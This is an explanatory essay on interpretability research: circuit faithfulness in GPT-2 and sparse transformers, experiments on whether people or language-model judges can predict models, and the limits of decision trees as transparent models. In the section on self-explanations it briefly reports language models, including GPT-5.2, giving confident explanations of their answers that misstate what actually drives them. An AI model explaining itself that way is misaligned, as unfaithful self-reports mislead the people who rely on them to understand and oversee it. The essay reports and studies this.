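If GPT-2 small finds the answer by discarding repeated names, it should have trouble when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned Mary again, and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from less than 1%. Mentioning John again instead did no harm. The researchers acknowledge that people could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

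In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) studied the same kind of sentence and drew a less favourable conclusion. Every name in their sentences is repeated, so discarding repeated names would leave none, yet the full model still preferred the right name about 89% of the time. They also ran the circuit alone, which Wang and colleagues had not done for these cases. The table shows the average gap between the scores of the right and wrong names.

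| Sentences | Full model | Circuit alone | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right name appears once | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Right name appears twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Right name appears three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

A circuit that outperforms its model does not describe it faithfully. Nainani and colleagues traced the difference in performance to the ablation. The circuit's definition allows only one word, the second mention of "John", to send information to the heads that detect repetition, and the ablation blocks information from the other words. That word is always the name to avoid, so the ablation steers the circuit toward the right answer in a way that doesn't happen in the full model.

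When Nainani and colleagues looked for the circuits that process the new sentences, they found all the same heads, with 92% and 85% of the connections in common. The list of parts therefore generalized much better than the three-step algorithm.

The original score of 87% also depends on how researchers do the ablation. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test with other reasonable choices, such as removing connections instead of whole heads, or replacing activations with those from one other sentence instead of an average. Some versions gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. The version closest to Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, which removed connections at particular word positions, typically gave scores well over 100%. Scores also varied widely between sentences, so the average can be good even when the match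 is poor on many of them.

For Miller and colleagues, the right ablation method depends on what researchers want to explain. Replacing activations with zero removes the information that the next word should be a name, while replacing them with averages from similar sentences keeps it. The first method suits researchers who want to explain how the model determines that a name comes next, and the second suits those interested only in which name it predicts. A score therefore means little without a description of the ablation.

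Removing part of a network may have a large effect that has little to do with the task researchers want to explain. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five newer language models. With one standard extraction method, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing the circuits of other tasks. With a second method, the difference was 5.4 points. The circuits consisted largely of the same multilayer perceptrons, which seem to be needed for almost everything the models do, so researchers learn little about how a model performs a particular task by removing them.

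Li and Subramani found that circuits made of individual neurons, or units, were more task-specific. Removing one of these circuits damaged its own task far more than other tasks. But the neurons that mattered changed from example to example. With the first method, neurons that recurred in at least half the examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit, compared with 89% for the components of circuits built from heads and whole multilayer perceptrons.

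### Networks trained to have small circuits

Researchers can train a network to be easier to explain, instead of searching an ordinary network for an explanation. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) adds interchange interventions to training, so the network learns to respond to these swaps as a chosen algorithm does. This requires researchers to know a suitable algorithm in advance.

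In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code. They forced most of the weights to be zero by keeping only the largest ones in each matrix after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each unit has few connections and people have fewer paths to trace.

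Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts, or circuit, that could do the task well while every other part stayed fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Keeping only the circuit preserved performance on the task, and removing only the circuit severely damaged it.

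The simplest circuit closes a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 nodes (units and the points where they read and write information) and nine connections. One unit in the first layer responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark. The circuit's main components have only 41 connections to the whole network, so the nine that matter are easier to pick out than they would be among thousands.

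A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another. One head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, and a second head makes the model output two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted two kinds of mistake from this mechanism. Two opening brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens only 0.05, so a long inner list can lead the model to close one bracket too few. Unmatched brackets in an earlier comment can lead it to close one too many.

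This is better evidence than the ablation scores because the explanation predicted errors that people would not expect from a model that seems to count brackets. Gao and colleagues also confirmed the effect of long lists in the model with no parts removed, so it can't be an artefact of ablation like the one in GPT-2. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

The ablation scores are open to doubt. A researcher in the Anthropic Fellows programme replicated the main results on simple stories, using tasks such as choosing the pronoun that fits a name. The researcher's post, *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, argues that the extracted circuits do not reflect the model's "true computations". Gao and colleagues' search selects a set of parts by how well they do the task with the rest of the model frozen, and the parts may do it differently than they would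 in the full model. Gao and colleagues write that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing.

Other sparse models have since given similar results. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a circuit that predicts "eat" when a hungry character goes looking for something. Setting the circuit's hunger neuron to a strongly negative value made "eat", "eating" and "ate" much less likely and unrelated verbs more likely. The paper also gives circuits for 15 further examples. In 14 of these, 50 neurons or fewer were enough to reach a faithfulness score of at least 0.95, and the median was 12 neurons.

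Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They have therefore begun to train sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with maps that translate between the two sets of activations. In one experiment, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to produce the other type. If this works for more complex behaviour, a sparse model could help explain a network that people actually use.

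### How much of the network an explanation covers

Causal tests cover only the inputs and parts that researchers choose. Hypothesis B passed all 16 swaps, but it is wrong about the input (0.5, 0.5). Under the hypothesis, the count and the carry should both be 0 because neither value is fully on, yet the network returns 1. Extending the hypothesis to all inputs is easy here because a network with two hidden units has a short formula.

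For language models, explanations cover far less. *MechRL* (2026) counts 144 heads, 12 multilayer perceptrons and about 32,000 connections between them in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues explain what 26 of the heads do in one kind of sentence. They did not investigate the multilayer perceptrons, although the model cannot do the task if all those after the first layer are removed. Gao and colleagues extracted circuits for 20 tasks but worked out only three by hand, chosen because they looked simple. Each took a researcher about a day.

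Explaining the last part of a behaviour can also take many more connections than explaining most of it. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), a language model with ordinary training needed 1,000 connections to reach 85% faithfulness on the indirect-object task, 4,000 to reach 90% and 16,000 to reach 95%. A version trained to resist misleading inputs needed only 2,000 for 95%. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, circuits typically account for 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour they are supposed to explain, and a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once.

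Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, measured coverage without first choosing a task. They set one weight at a time to zero, recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied and calculated

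recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored there − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss).

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim checked each rule on ten text samples not used to write it. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.00 to 2.10, and restoring it only where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.02. The recovery is 0.8, the share of the increase that was reversed. For a rule to pass, restoring the weight where the rule applied had to give a recovery of at least 0.75, and restoring it everywhere else could give at most 0.25. The rule also could not apply to more than half the text.

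| Model | Sampled nonzero weights with a reliable rule (%) |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0 |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6 |
| Ordinary version of the same story model | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model | 0.4 |

Sparse training helps, and about a quarter of the weights with large effects in the sparse models had a reliable rule. But most nonzero weights had none, even in models designed to be easy to explain. A rule also shows only when a weight matters, not what it contributes. The figures for ordinary models may be low partly because the method explains single weights, while such models often spread one function over many. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim hope to apply their method to the most capable models once researchers find a better way to divide those models into parts.

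## The view that a person must be able to follow the computation

An account of a network, such as the complete list of its weights and biases, can pass every causal test and still be of no use to people. A computer can use that list to calculate exactly the effect of any change to the network's internals. If correct predictions were enough, every network with public weights would be transparent, and the causal standard would require no more than the access standard.

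Supporters of the simulation standard avoid this result by treating transparency as relative to a particular mind. On their view, a correct account makes a network transparent only to those who can use it. Humphreys likewise defines opacity relative to what a particular agent knows. Lipton writes that in the strictest sense a model is transparent if a person can "contemplate the entire model at once", which suggests that a transparent model must be simple. He then gives a more practical test, which is whether a person can step through every calculation in a reasonable time.

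How much a person can simulate also depends on the aids allowed. Belle and Papantonis (2020), in *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, require people to work out a model's decision in their heads. They point out that this would be impossible for a model with a very large number of simple rules, while a neural network with no hidden layers might be easy enough. Lipton sets only a time limit, so a calculator could let someone pass his test on a model they couldn't otherwise simulate in time.

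### Calculation and intelligibility

In a related idea from philosophy of science, de Regt and Dieks (2005, *A contextual approach to scientific understanding*) propose that a theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognise its characteristic qualitative consequences without exact calculations. For example, someone who thinks of a gas as many moving molecules can see, without using an equation, that heating it in a sealed container will raise the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often.

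Lipton's test requires a person to follow the computation, while de Regt and Dieks's criterion requires them to recognize its qualitative results. A person can do one without the other. Someone who puts 0 and 1 into the exclusive-or network and follows the arithmetic will get the right output, but may not know what larger inputs would produce. Someone else may notice that h1 raises the output as the sum of the inputs grows, and that once the sum passes 1, h2 lowers it twice as fast as h1 raises it. This person can say at once that the output rises to a peak and then keeps falling. If training had produced weights such as 0.8137 and −1.9264, the arithmetic would take longer, but the qualitative account would be just as easy to use.

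The difference matters more for larger networks. GPT-2 small needs more than 100 million multiplications to predict one token. At one multiplication a second, a person would need over three years without a break, so a language model is not simulatable under any plausible reading of "reasonable time". At least some of its behaviours can still be intelligible. Gao and colleagues used a qualitative understanding of one circuit to predict that their sparse model would close a long list with too few brackets, without having to work through the whole model's arithmetic.

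de Regt and Dieks also hold that intelligibility depends on context and can change over time. A theory that baffles one generation of scientists may be intelligible to the next, which has other skills. If the same is true of networks, nobody can tell whether a network is intelligible by inspecting it alone, and researchers have to test people.

### Working through models by hand

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 people recruited online to work through the calculations of a decision tree, a logistic regression (which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability), and a tiny neural network with three ReLU units in a hidden layer. The inputs had names like a and b, so knowledge of the subject could not help. For the logistic regression and the network, a worksheet listed what to multiply and add,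 with a box for each result.

Slack and colleagues asked participants to work out the model's yes-or-no answer for one input, then to give its answer after a slight change to that input. Participants could see their earlier working but had no boxes for redoing it. The table gives results for the 930 people who passed an attention check and said they had tried their best. Random guessing would score 50% in each of the first two columns and 25% in the last.

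| Model | Correct on the first input (%) | Correct after the change (%) | Correct on both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77.1 | 77.3 | 63.9 |
| Logistic regression | 63.7 | 62.3 | 45.7 |
| Neural network | 59.8 | 53.7 | 36.2 |

The first task is close to Lipton's test. The second is closer to de Regt and Dieks's criterion, since people had to judge the effect of a change without recalculating everything. They also spent much less time on this task, which suggests that they did not repeat all the arithmetic. With the neural network, people did better than chance on the first task but not clearly better than chance on the second. Many of those who completed the worksheet had apparently not learned how the network would respond to a small change.

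Slack and colleagues also counted the operations a computer performs to run each model. One tree took 17 operations on one input and 32 on another. People needed more time as the number of operations rose, and some spent over half an hour on a network. Accuracy fell clearly with the number of operations only for the trees. The networks all needed more operations than the logistic regressions, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the number of operations from that of the kind of model. Slack and colleagues suspect that people struggle with any model that takes more than about 100 operations, but the only models in the study that took that many were networks.

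The scores also depend on who took part and how the researchers presented the models. Some participants may not have understood the worksheets, and engineers would probably have done better. On the first input, the gap between logistic regression and the network was small enough to be due to chance, perhaps because the two worksheets looked so similar.

### Knowing what a model will do and catching its mistakes

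One reason to want people to be able to follow a model is that they might then notice when it goes wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018). In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Some had a model with two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, while others had one with eight. Some could see the formula, in which each bathroom added $350,000 and each square foot $1,000, and the rest saw only the model's prediction. Within an experiment, everyone who had a model saw the same apartments and nearly always the same predictions, so differences in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

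The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Those given a model guessed what it would predict for each apartment, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the two-input formula guessed the model's predictions best, while people who saw the eight-input formula did worse than those who saw no formula. Showing people a model's formula can therefore make the model harder to predict if the formula is too long.

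Being able to predict the model's output did not lead people to use the model better. On ordinary apartments, the average participant would have been more accurate if they had copied the model's predictions instead of adjusting them. Yet people shown the two-input model and its formula stayed no closer to the model's predictions than people given the eight-input model without its formula.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model overpriced it because it added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see the model's formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. A second experiment had the same result after prices were reduced to a tenth to bring them closer to those in the rest of the country.

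In the third experiment, people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that a screen full of numbers had distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. They tested this in the fourth experiment by warning some participants that the apartment was unusual. People who saw the formula again corrected the mistake less when they got no warning, but there was no significant difference among those who were warned.

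These results count against the assumption that people who can simulate a model will also supervise it well, but they do not show that a readable formula is useless for finding mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had chosen the unusual apartments by reading the formula, whose two coefficients made it obvious that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. The researchers knew what they were looking for. Seeing the same coefficients did not help the participants, who were estimating one price after another, to notice the fault.

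### Whether explanations help people predict

Many researchers now use "simulatability" in a looser sense than Lipton's. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) calls a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs. A person can do this without following the computation, just as anyone can predict that a pocket calculator will return 4 for 2 + 2 without knowing how its circuits add. The looser sense lets researchers test networks that nobody could work through by hand, by checking whether an explanation helps people predict the network's behaviour.

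Hase and Bansal gave this test to 32 students who had taken courses in computer science or statistics. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, or predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The students predicted the models' outputs first without explanations and then with them. In one version of the test, they saw explanations for some inputs and made predictions about others. In the other, they saw an explanation for one input and predicted what the model would do with an altered version of it. Hase and Bansal made sure that the models were wrong as often as they were right, so that students could not score well just by giving the true answer.

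The 2,166 responses showed a clear benefit in only two cases. LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to a network's behaviour near one input, raised accuracy on the income data by 11.3 percentage points. Explanations that pointed to a similar training example raised accuracy on altered inputs by 9.5 points. Both figures have a margin of error of about nine points, so the true benefits could be small, and the experiment may have missed benefits from some of the other methods. Combining four kinds of explanation did not clearly help in either version of the test.

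A true explanation can fail to help people predict what a model will do. In one example, a method called Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as a sufficient condition for the model to classify a film review as positive. When the word was replaced with "teary", the rule no longer applied, so students could not tell from it that the classification would change. To predict the effect of such a change, people need to know which conditions are necessary as well as which are sufficient.

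The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people predicted better with explanations they rated highly, although they had too little data to rule out a modest link.

A more recent experiment with a language model similarly found that people felt better informed than they were. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 people GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and asked them to predict its answer to a related one. When participants could also read GPT-4's explanation of its first answer, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Explanations helped most when they stated a rule that GPT-4 also applied to the second question. Others contained a persuasive detail irrelevant to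 the second answer, which led some people to switch from a correct prediction to a wrong one. Testing people's predictions is therefore a better way to measure whether they understand a model than asking them.

### Language models in place of people

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a language model to make the predictions instead. If transparency is a relation between a model and a mind, this substitution changes what is being tested. A language model with access to a computer can run any network exactly from its weights. If that counted, every network with public weights would be simulatable, however large. The language model's predictions are useful only as an estimate of what people could do, and only if language models and people respond to explanations in similar ways.

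There is some evidence that they do. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) compared simple trained algorithms with people on three tasks, including one of Hase and Bansal's, and reported that the algorithms did relatively well with explanations that helped people. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) relies on a similar correlation. The researchers train a separate model on each type of explanation, and another without explanations, to estimate how useful each type would be to people.

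Hong and Roth's results are less encouraging. Their language-model judge made the same prediction as the human participants only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Explanations raised people's accuracy by two percentage points, but raised a stronger judge's by about 15 and a weaker judge's by about 31. These gains are not strictly comparable, because the judges saw explanations from more models and could decline to guess. Still, testing only the judges would have greatly overstated how much the explanations helped people.

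A judge can also score well without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to act as judges and predict the outputs of text classifiers. As in Hase and Bansal's experiment, the classifiers were wrong on half the test cases, so a judge that always gave the true answer would score 50%. On several datasets, judges given only a description of the task and the names of the categories scored above 70%, so they must have made many of the same mistakes as the classifier.

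Adding explanations changed the scores little, even when the explanations differed greatly in quality. One method described a classifier's concept of a dentist with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry". Another gave "scholarship" and "professor" as signs that someone was not a dentist. Both methods averaged 0.712 on the group of professions that included dentists.

Replacing the category names with labels such as "Class 1" stops judges from answering from general knowledge alone, but an explanation can then help them just by revealing which category each label stands for. Poché and colleagues tested an explanation that did only this, and it beat every real explanation method despite containing no information about how the classifier worked. Their judges had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so stronger models may use explanations better.

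In a later study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) separated information about the model from information about the question. They gave a judge one language model's step-by-step reasoning about a question and asked it to predict answers to another question about the same passage. A Llama model's reasoning raised the judge's accuracy by 24.0 percentage points on that model's answers and by an average of 18.2 points on other models' answers. About three quarters of the gain therefore came from information that would help predict any model's answers, such as a reminder of what the passage did not mention.

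The remaining quarter may still be real information about the model. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, make the best case for this from tests of 18 language models. Each model judged a case, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer to a similar case that differed in at most two details. Mayne and colleagues measure the value of an explanation by

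(accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it).

For example, an explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 79% scores 0.3 because it removes three tenths of the errors. The 18 models scored between 0.11 and 0.37. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that the models have some information about themselves that an outside observer lacks.

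Mayne and colleagues conclude that the explanations are often faithful, because they define a faithful explanation as one that should help an observer predict related answers. Hong and Roth use a similar test but do not draw this conclusion, because an explanation can help people predict a model without describing what happens inside it. Explanations can also mislead. In 5–15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. For instance, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and its explanation was that it preferred not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

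A score also depends on who reads the explanation. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that explanations from models trained to explain themselves helped weak judges, but strong judges did better with no explanation. The models made confident, specific claims about what would change their behaviour, and these were often wrong. If explanations affect weak and strong judges differently, researchers need to know which judges resemble people before they can draw conclusions about people.

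Other automated tests, such as those Bai and Ma ran on CRATE, score descriptions of single units by how well they predict activations. A description can score well by capturing when a unit is active, without explaining what the unit contributes to the output. For example, "active when both inputs are 1" would score perfectly for h2 on the four inputs of the exclusive-or network, but it leaves out that h2 lowers the output. Even with accurate descriptions of a million units, a person might not be able to combine them to predict what the whole network will do.

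### Proofs that nobody can survey

Mathematicians have faced a similar question about proofs. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map, using a computer to check far more cases than a person could. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that nobody can read and check this proof from beginning to end, so mathematicians who accept it are relying partly on an experiment with a machine. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI, Claude, to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge released the proof on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The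 next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), too soon for anyone to have read all 17 million lines. Opponents of the simulation standard can argue from such cases that people can have good reason to rely on a computation without following it. That is right about correctness, provided that someone can state exactly what the machine should check. The check does not settle whether anyone understands why the Riemann hypothesis is true. Similarly, a machine could prove that the exclusive-or network never returns more than 1, and people could rely on this limit without knowing that h2 enforces it.

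## Are decision trees as transparent as their reputation?

Decision trees are the standard example of a transparent model, so they are a good case for checking whether a model with readable parts is readable as a whole. Each test usually examines one input, and its result determines the next test, until the case reaches a leaf, which holds the output. A tree for exclusive-or tests x1 and then, on both branches, x2. It has three tests and four leaves, one for each combination of input values, and is as easy to read as the function's truth table.

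The statistician Leo Breiman, who helped invent one of the main methods of building decision trees from data, gave trees "an A+ on interpretability" in *Statistical Modeling* (2001), but thought them only good, not great, at prediction. He gave random forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability, because few people could work out how the votes of a hundred trees produced a result. These grades were his opinion, not experimental findings. By then, researchers had known for almost twenty years that experts could fail to understand a tree about their own subject, even when it was perfectly accurate.

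### Chess trees that experts could not read

In 1979 the computer scientist Ross Quinlan developed ID3, a program that builds decision trees from examples, and he later applied it to chess endgames. People chose the features that described each position, and ID3 arranged tests of those features into a tree. Given every position in an endgame, it could produce a tree that classified all of them correctly. Some of Quinlan's trees ran five times as fast as the best rules people had written.

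The AI researcher Donald Michie reported that chess experts found no sense at all in one such tree, "just a total blackout". Quinlan repeated this account in 1991 and agreed with Michie that such a tree does not count as knowledge. Michie argued that learned rules should fit a "human window", meaning that people can remember them and apply them in their heads.

Shapiro (1983), in *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems*, made a similar demand. He called a rule "brain-compatible" if a person can understand it and check it mentally on any given case. His reasons were practical. In 1975, productivity at the Hoogovens steel mill fell abruptly after the company installed a highly automated control system. An inquiry found that the operators did not fully understand the control programs, so they stood back and intervened too late when something went wrong.

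Shapiro and his colleague Tim Niblett proposed a remedy called structured induction. Shapiro tried it on a chess endgame in which White has a king and a pawn one square from promotion, Black has a king and a rook, and White moves next. The task was to determine which of the 209,718 legal positions White can win. The chess masters he consulted thought that nobody could write a complete set of rules for this.

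In structured induction, an expert divides the problem into subproblems that chess players recognise, such as whether Black is threatening checkmate. The expert keeps dividing these until a programmer can code every remaining feature directly. ID3 then builds a small tree for each subproblem from the expert's examples, starting at the lowest level. Each tree becomes a single named feature in the tree above it. Shapiro's solution to the endgame had nine small trees on four levels, and his thesis includes a tutorial manual for human players.

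Shapiro also built single large trees for the same endgame, and these classified every position correctly too, but a chess player could recognise the intermediate questions in the structured version. In a single large tree, a player can read each test and follow a position to its leaf without learning why the tests come in that order or what they establish together. Such a tree can meet the component standard and still lack what Creel calls functional transparency, which is knowledge of the high-level rules.

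The evidence that experts found these trees unreadable comes mainly from reports like Michie's, not from measurements of comprehension. Shapiro also notes that experts could understand and mentally check the rules that another researcher's program had learned for diagnosing soya bean diseases, which was a simpler problem.

### A small network and a very large tree

Lipton says that a deep tree could be less transparent than a compact network but does not give an example. One example has 20 binary inputs arranged in ten pairs. The correct output is 1 if both inputs in at least one pair are on, and 0 otherwise.

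A network can compute this with 11 units. Each of the first ten handles one pair, with members a and b, and computes

h = ReLU(a + b − 1),

which is 1 if both members are on and 0 otherwise. The second hidden unit of the exclusive-or network does the same thing. The eleventh unit adds up the ten activations and returns 1 if the total is at least 1, and 0 if it is not. All 30 weights equal 1, so a person can take in the whole network at once.

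A decision tree that tests one input at a time needs at least 1,024 leaves. This bound comes from the inputs in which exactly one member of every pair is on. Each pair allows two choices, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such inputs, and the correct output for all of them is 0.

If two of these inputs reached the same leaf, they would differ in at least one pair, where the first has (1, 0) and the second has (0, 1). Both inputs gave the same results on every test along the path, so none of those tests can have examined either member of this pair. If the pair in the first input is changed from (1, 0) to (1, 1), the test results stay the same, so the altered input reaches the same leaf and gets the output 0. But both members of a pair are now on, so the output should be 1. A correct tree therefore needs a separate leaf for each of the 1,024 inputs.

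A tree that takes the pairs in order has 2,047 leaves, 1,024 for the output 0 and 1,023 for the output 1. An eleventh pair would add one unit to the network but double the minimum number of leaves for 0 in the tree.

The example proves Lipton's point about the total size of a model, but not about the work needed for a single prediction. Following this large tree for a particular input takes at most 20 tests. The comparison also favours the network, because a person chose its weights. A trained network would probably be less tidy, and might be harder to read than its 11 units suggest.

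The size of the tree also depends on what its tests can examine. If a single test could check whether both members of a pair are on, ten tests and 11 leaves would be enough. Structured induction would produce such a tree by building a two-test tree for each pair, then using each result as a feature. The network's hidden units supply the same ten features. Suitable intermediate concepts can therefore help make a model compact enough to read, but an ordinary decision tree has none.

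### Tests that a path does not need

The path a decision tree takes to a leaf, which people usually treat as the explanation for the output, may contain tests that the output does not depend on. Suppose that in the ten-pair example only the first member of each of the first nine pairs is on, and both members of the tenth pair are on. The tree that takes the pairs in order makes 20 tests before it returns 1. The last two results are a sufficient reason for the output, because they guarantee it whatever the other 18 inputs are.

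In *On Explaining Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020) use the same function to show that a path can be longer than the reason it contains by any amount, even when removing any node would make the tree less accurate. They call such a path redundant. Their example is a small tree that predicts from the weather whether someone will play tennis. For an overcast day with high humidity, the path tests both humidity and outlook and predicts that the person will play. But the tree makes the same prediction for every overcast day, so humidity is irrelevant to this prediction.

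For some functions, every correct decision tree has a path with redundant tests. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) prove this in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* for the function that returns 1 if at least one of m inputs is on. A correct tree can test the inputs in any order, but it must have a path on which the first m − 1 inputs tested are off and the last is on. That path has m tests, but the last result alone is a sufficient reason for the output of 1.

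They also measured how common redundancy is in trees grown from 67 public datasets. Some trees were grown with Interpretable AI, a commercial program for building readable trees, and others with ITI, an academic program. The table shows the share of paths that were redundant and the share of all possible inputs that those paths covered.

| Program | Redundant paths, average (%) | Inputs covered, average (%) | Inputs covered, highest (%) |
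|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable AI | 32.1 | 20.1 | 89 |
| ITI | 46.9 | 37.7 | 98 |

The trees from Interpretable AI were at most six tests deep, so redundancy is not confined to huge trees. Izza and colleagues also list 24 example trees from textbooks, surveys and research papers, all of which have at least one redundant path. In published trees from methods designed to find the best small tree, 55–75% of the paths were redundant.

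Redundancy can be much worse in deep trees. One path in a tree that ITI grew from thyroid disease data had 40 tests, although five or six inputs were enough to guarantee its output. Part of this difference arises because ITI's trees can test the same input several times along one path.

Izza and colleagues conclude that people should not regard decision trees as interpretable if interpretability means having short explanations. This conclusion depends on what the path through the tree is supposed to explain. The path is an accurate and complete record of the tests the program ran, but it can mislead people about what the output depends on. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it refused a loan because of a low income and a recent change of address, when the tree would have refused anyone with that income. The applicant might then wrongly think that not moving could have helped.

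A computer can easily remove the redundancy. The program takes each input on the path in turn and checks whether letting it vary freely would open a route to a leaf with a different output. If not, it drops that input from the explanation. This took 0.06 seconds on average for all the paths in a tree from Interpretable AI. But the shortened reason is a post-hoc explanation, because a separate program has to extract it from the path. Rudin's argument that an interpretable model is its own explanation therefore holds for the full list of tests on the path, but not for the shorter reason.

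### How people read trees

Experiments have not shown that trees are the easiest kind of model to read. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule...* (Huysmans and colleagues, 2011), participants solved problems using models in different formats. They were more accurate, faster and more confident with decision tables, which set out conditions and outcomes in a grid, than with trees or rules, and they found the tables easiest to use. The participants were not experienced users of such models, and experts might have done better with trees. Still, a table and a tree can represent the same function, so how easily people can read a model depends partly on how it is presented.

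In a survey the same year, Hiva Allahyari and Niklas Lavesson found that users considered trees more understandable than sets of rules. That survey recorded opinions, which are weaker evidence than performance on a task.

Piltaver and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible*, asked 69 people 98 questions about a variety of trees to find out what makes some trees harder to read than others. The most important factor was how deep in the tree people had to look to answer, ahead of the number of leaves and the number of branches at each test. This supports Lipton's distinction between the size of a model and the work needed for one prediction, since a question about a shallow leaf can be easy even in a large tree. A large tree can still be hard to understand as a whole. To work out from the ten-pair tree that the output depends on complete pairs, a reader would have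 to compare many leaves at the ends of long paths.

### Questions that are easy for trees and hard for networks

The best argument for trees concerns how easily a computer can answer questions about their outputs, so it does not depend on people reading them. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares models in this way. A question counts as easy if some algorithm always answers it in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. NP-complete problems have no such algorithm unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. The table gives the paper's results for models with binary inputs and outputs. The linear models return 1 when a weighted sum of their inputs reaches a threshold.

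| Question | Tree | Linear model | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| How few inputs would have to change to change the output? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Do these particular values guarantee the output? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| How few values are enough to guarantee the output? | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| If some values are fixed, how many ways of choosing the rest give the output 1? | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

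The class coNP contains the problems whose "no" answers are easy to check, and its complete problems are also hard if P ≠ NP. Researchers believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder still. #P-complete problems are the counting versions of hard search problems. Under the usual assumptions, trees are therefore easier to analyse than networks on all four questions.

Trees are easier because the path to each leaf lists the conditions for reaching it. To find out whether some values guarantee the output, a program checks, for each leaf with a different output, that the values conflict with a test on its path. To find the fewest values that must change to alter the output, it works up from the leaves. It assigns 0 to each leaf whose output differs from the present one and infinity to the rest. To each test, it assigns the smaller of the number for the branch the input already follows and one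 plus the number for the other branch. The number at the root is the fewest changes needed, which is 1 for the input (1, 1) in the exclusive-or tree.

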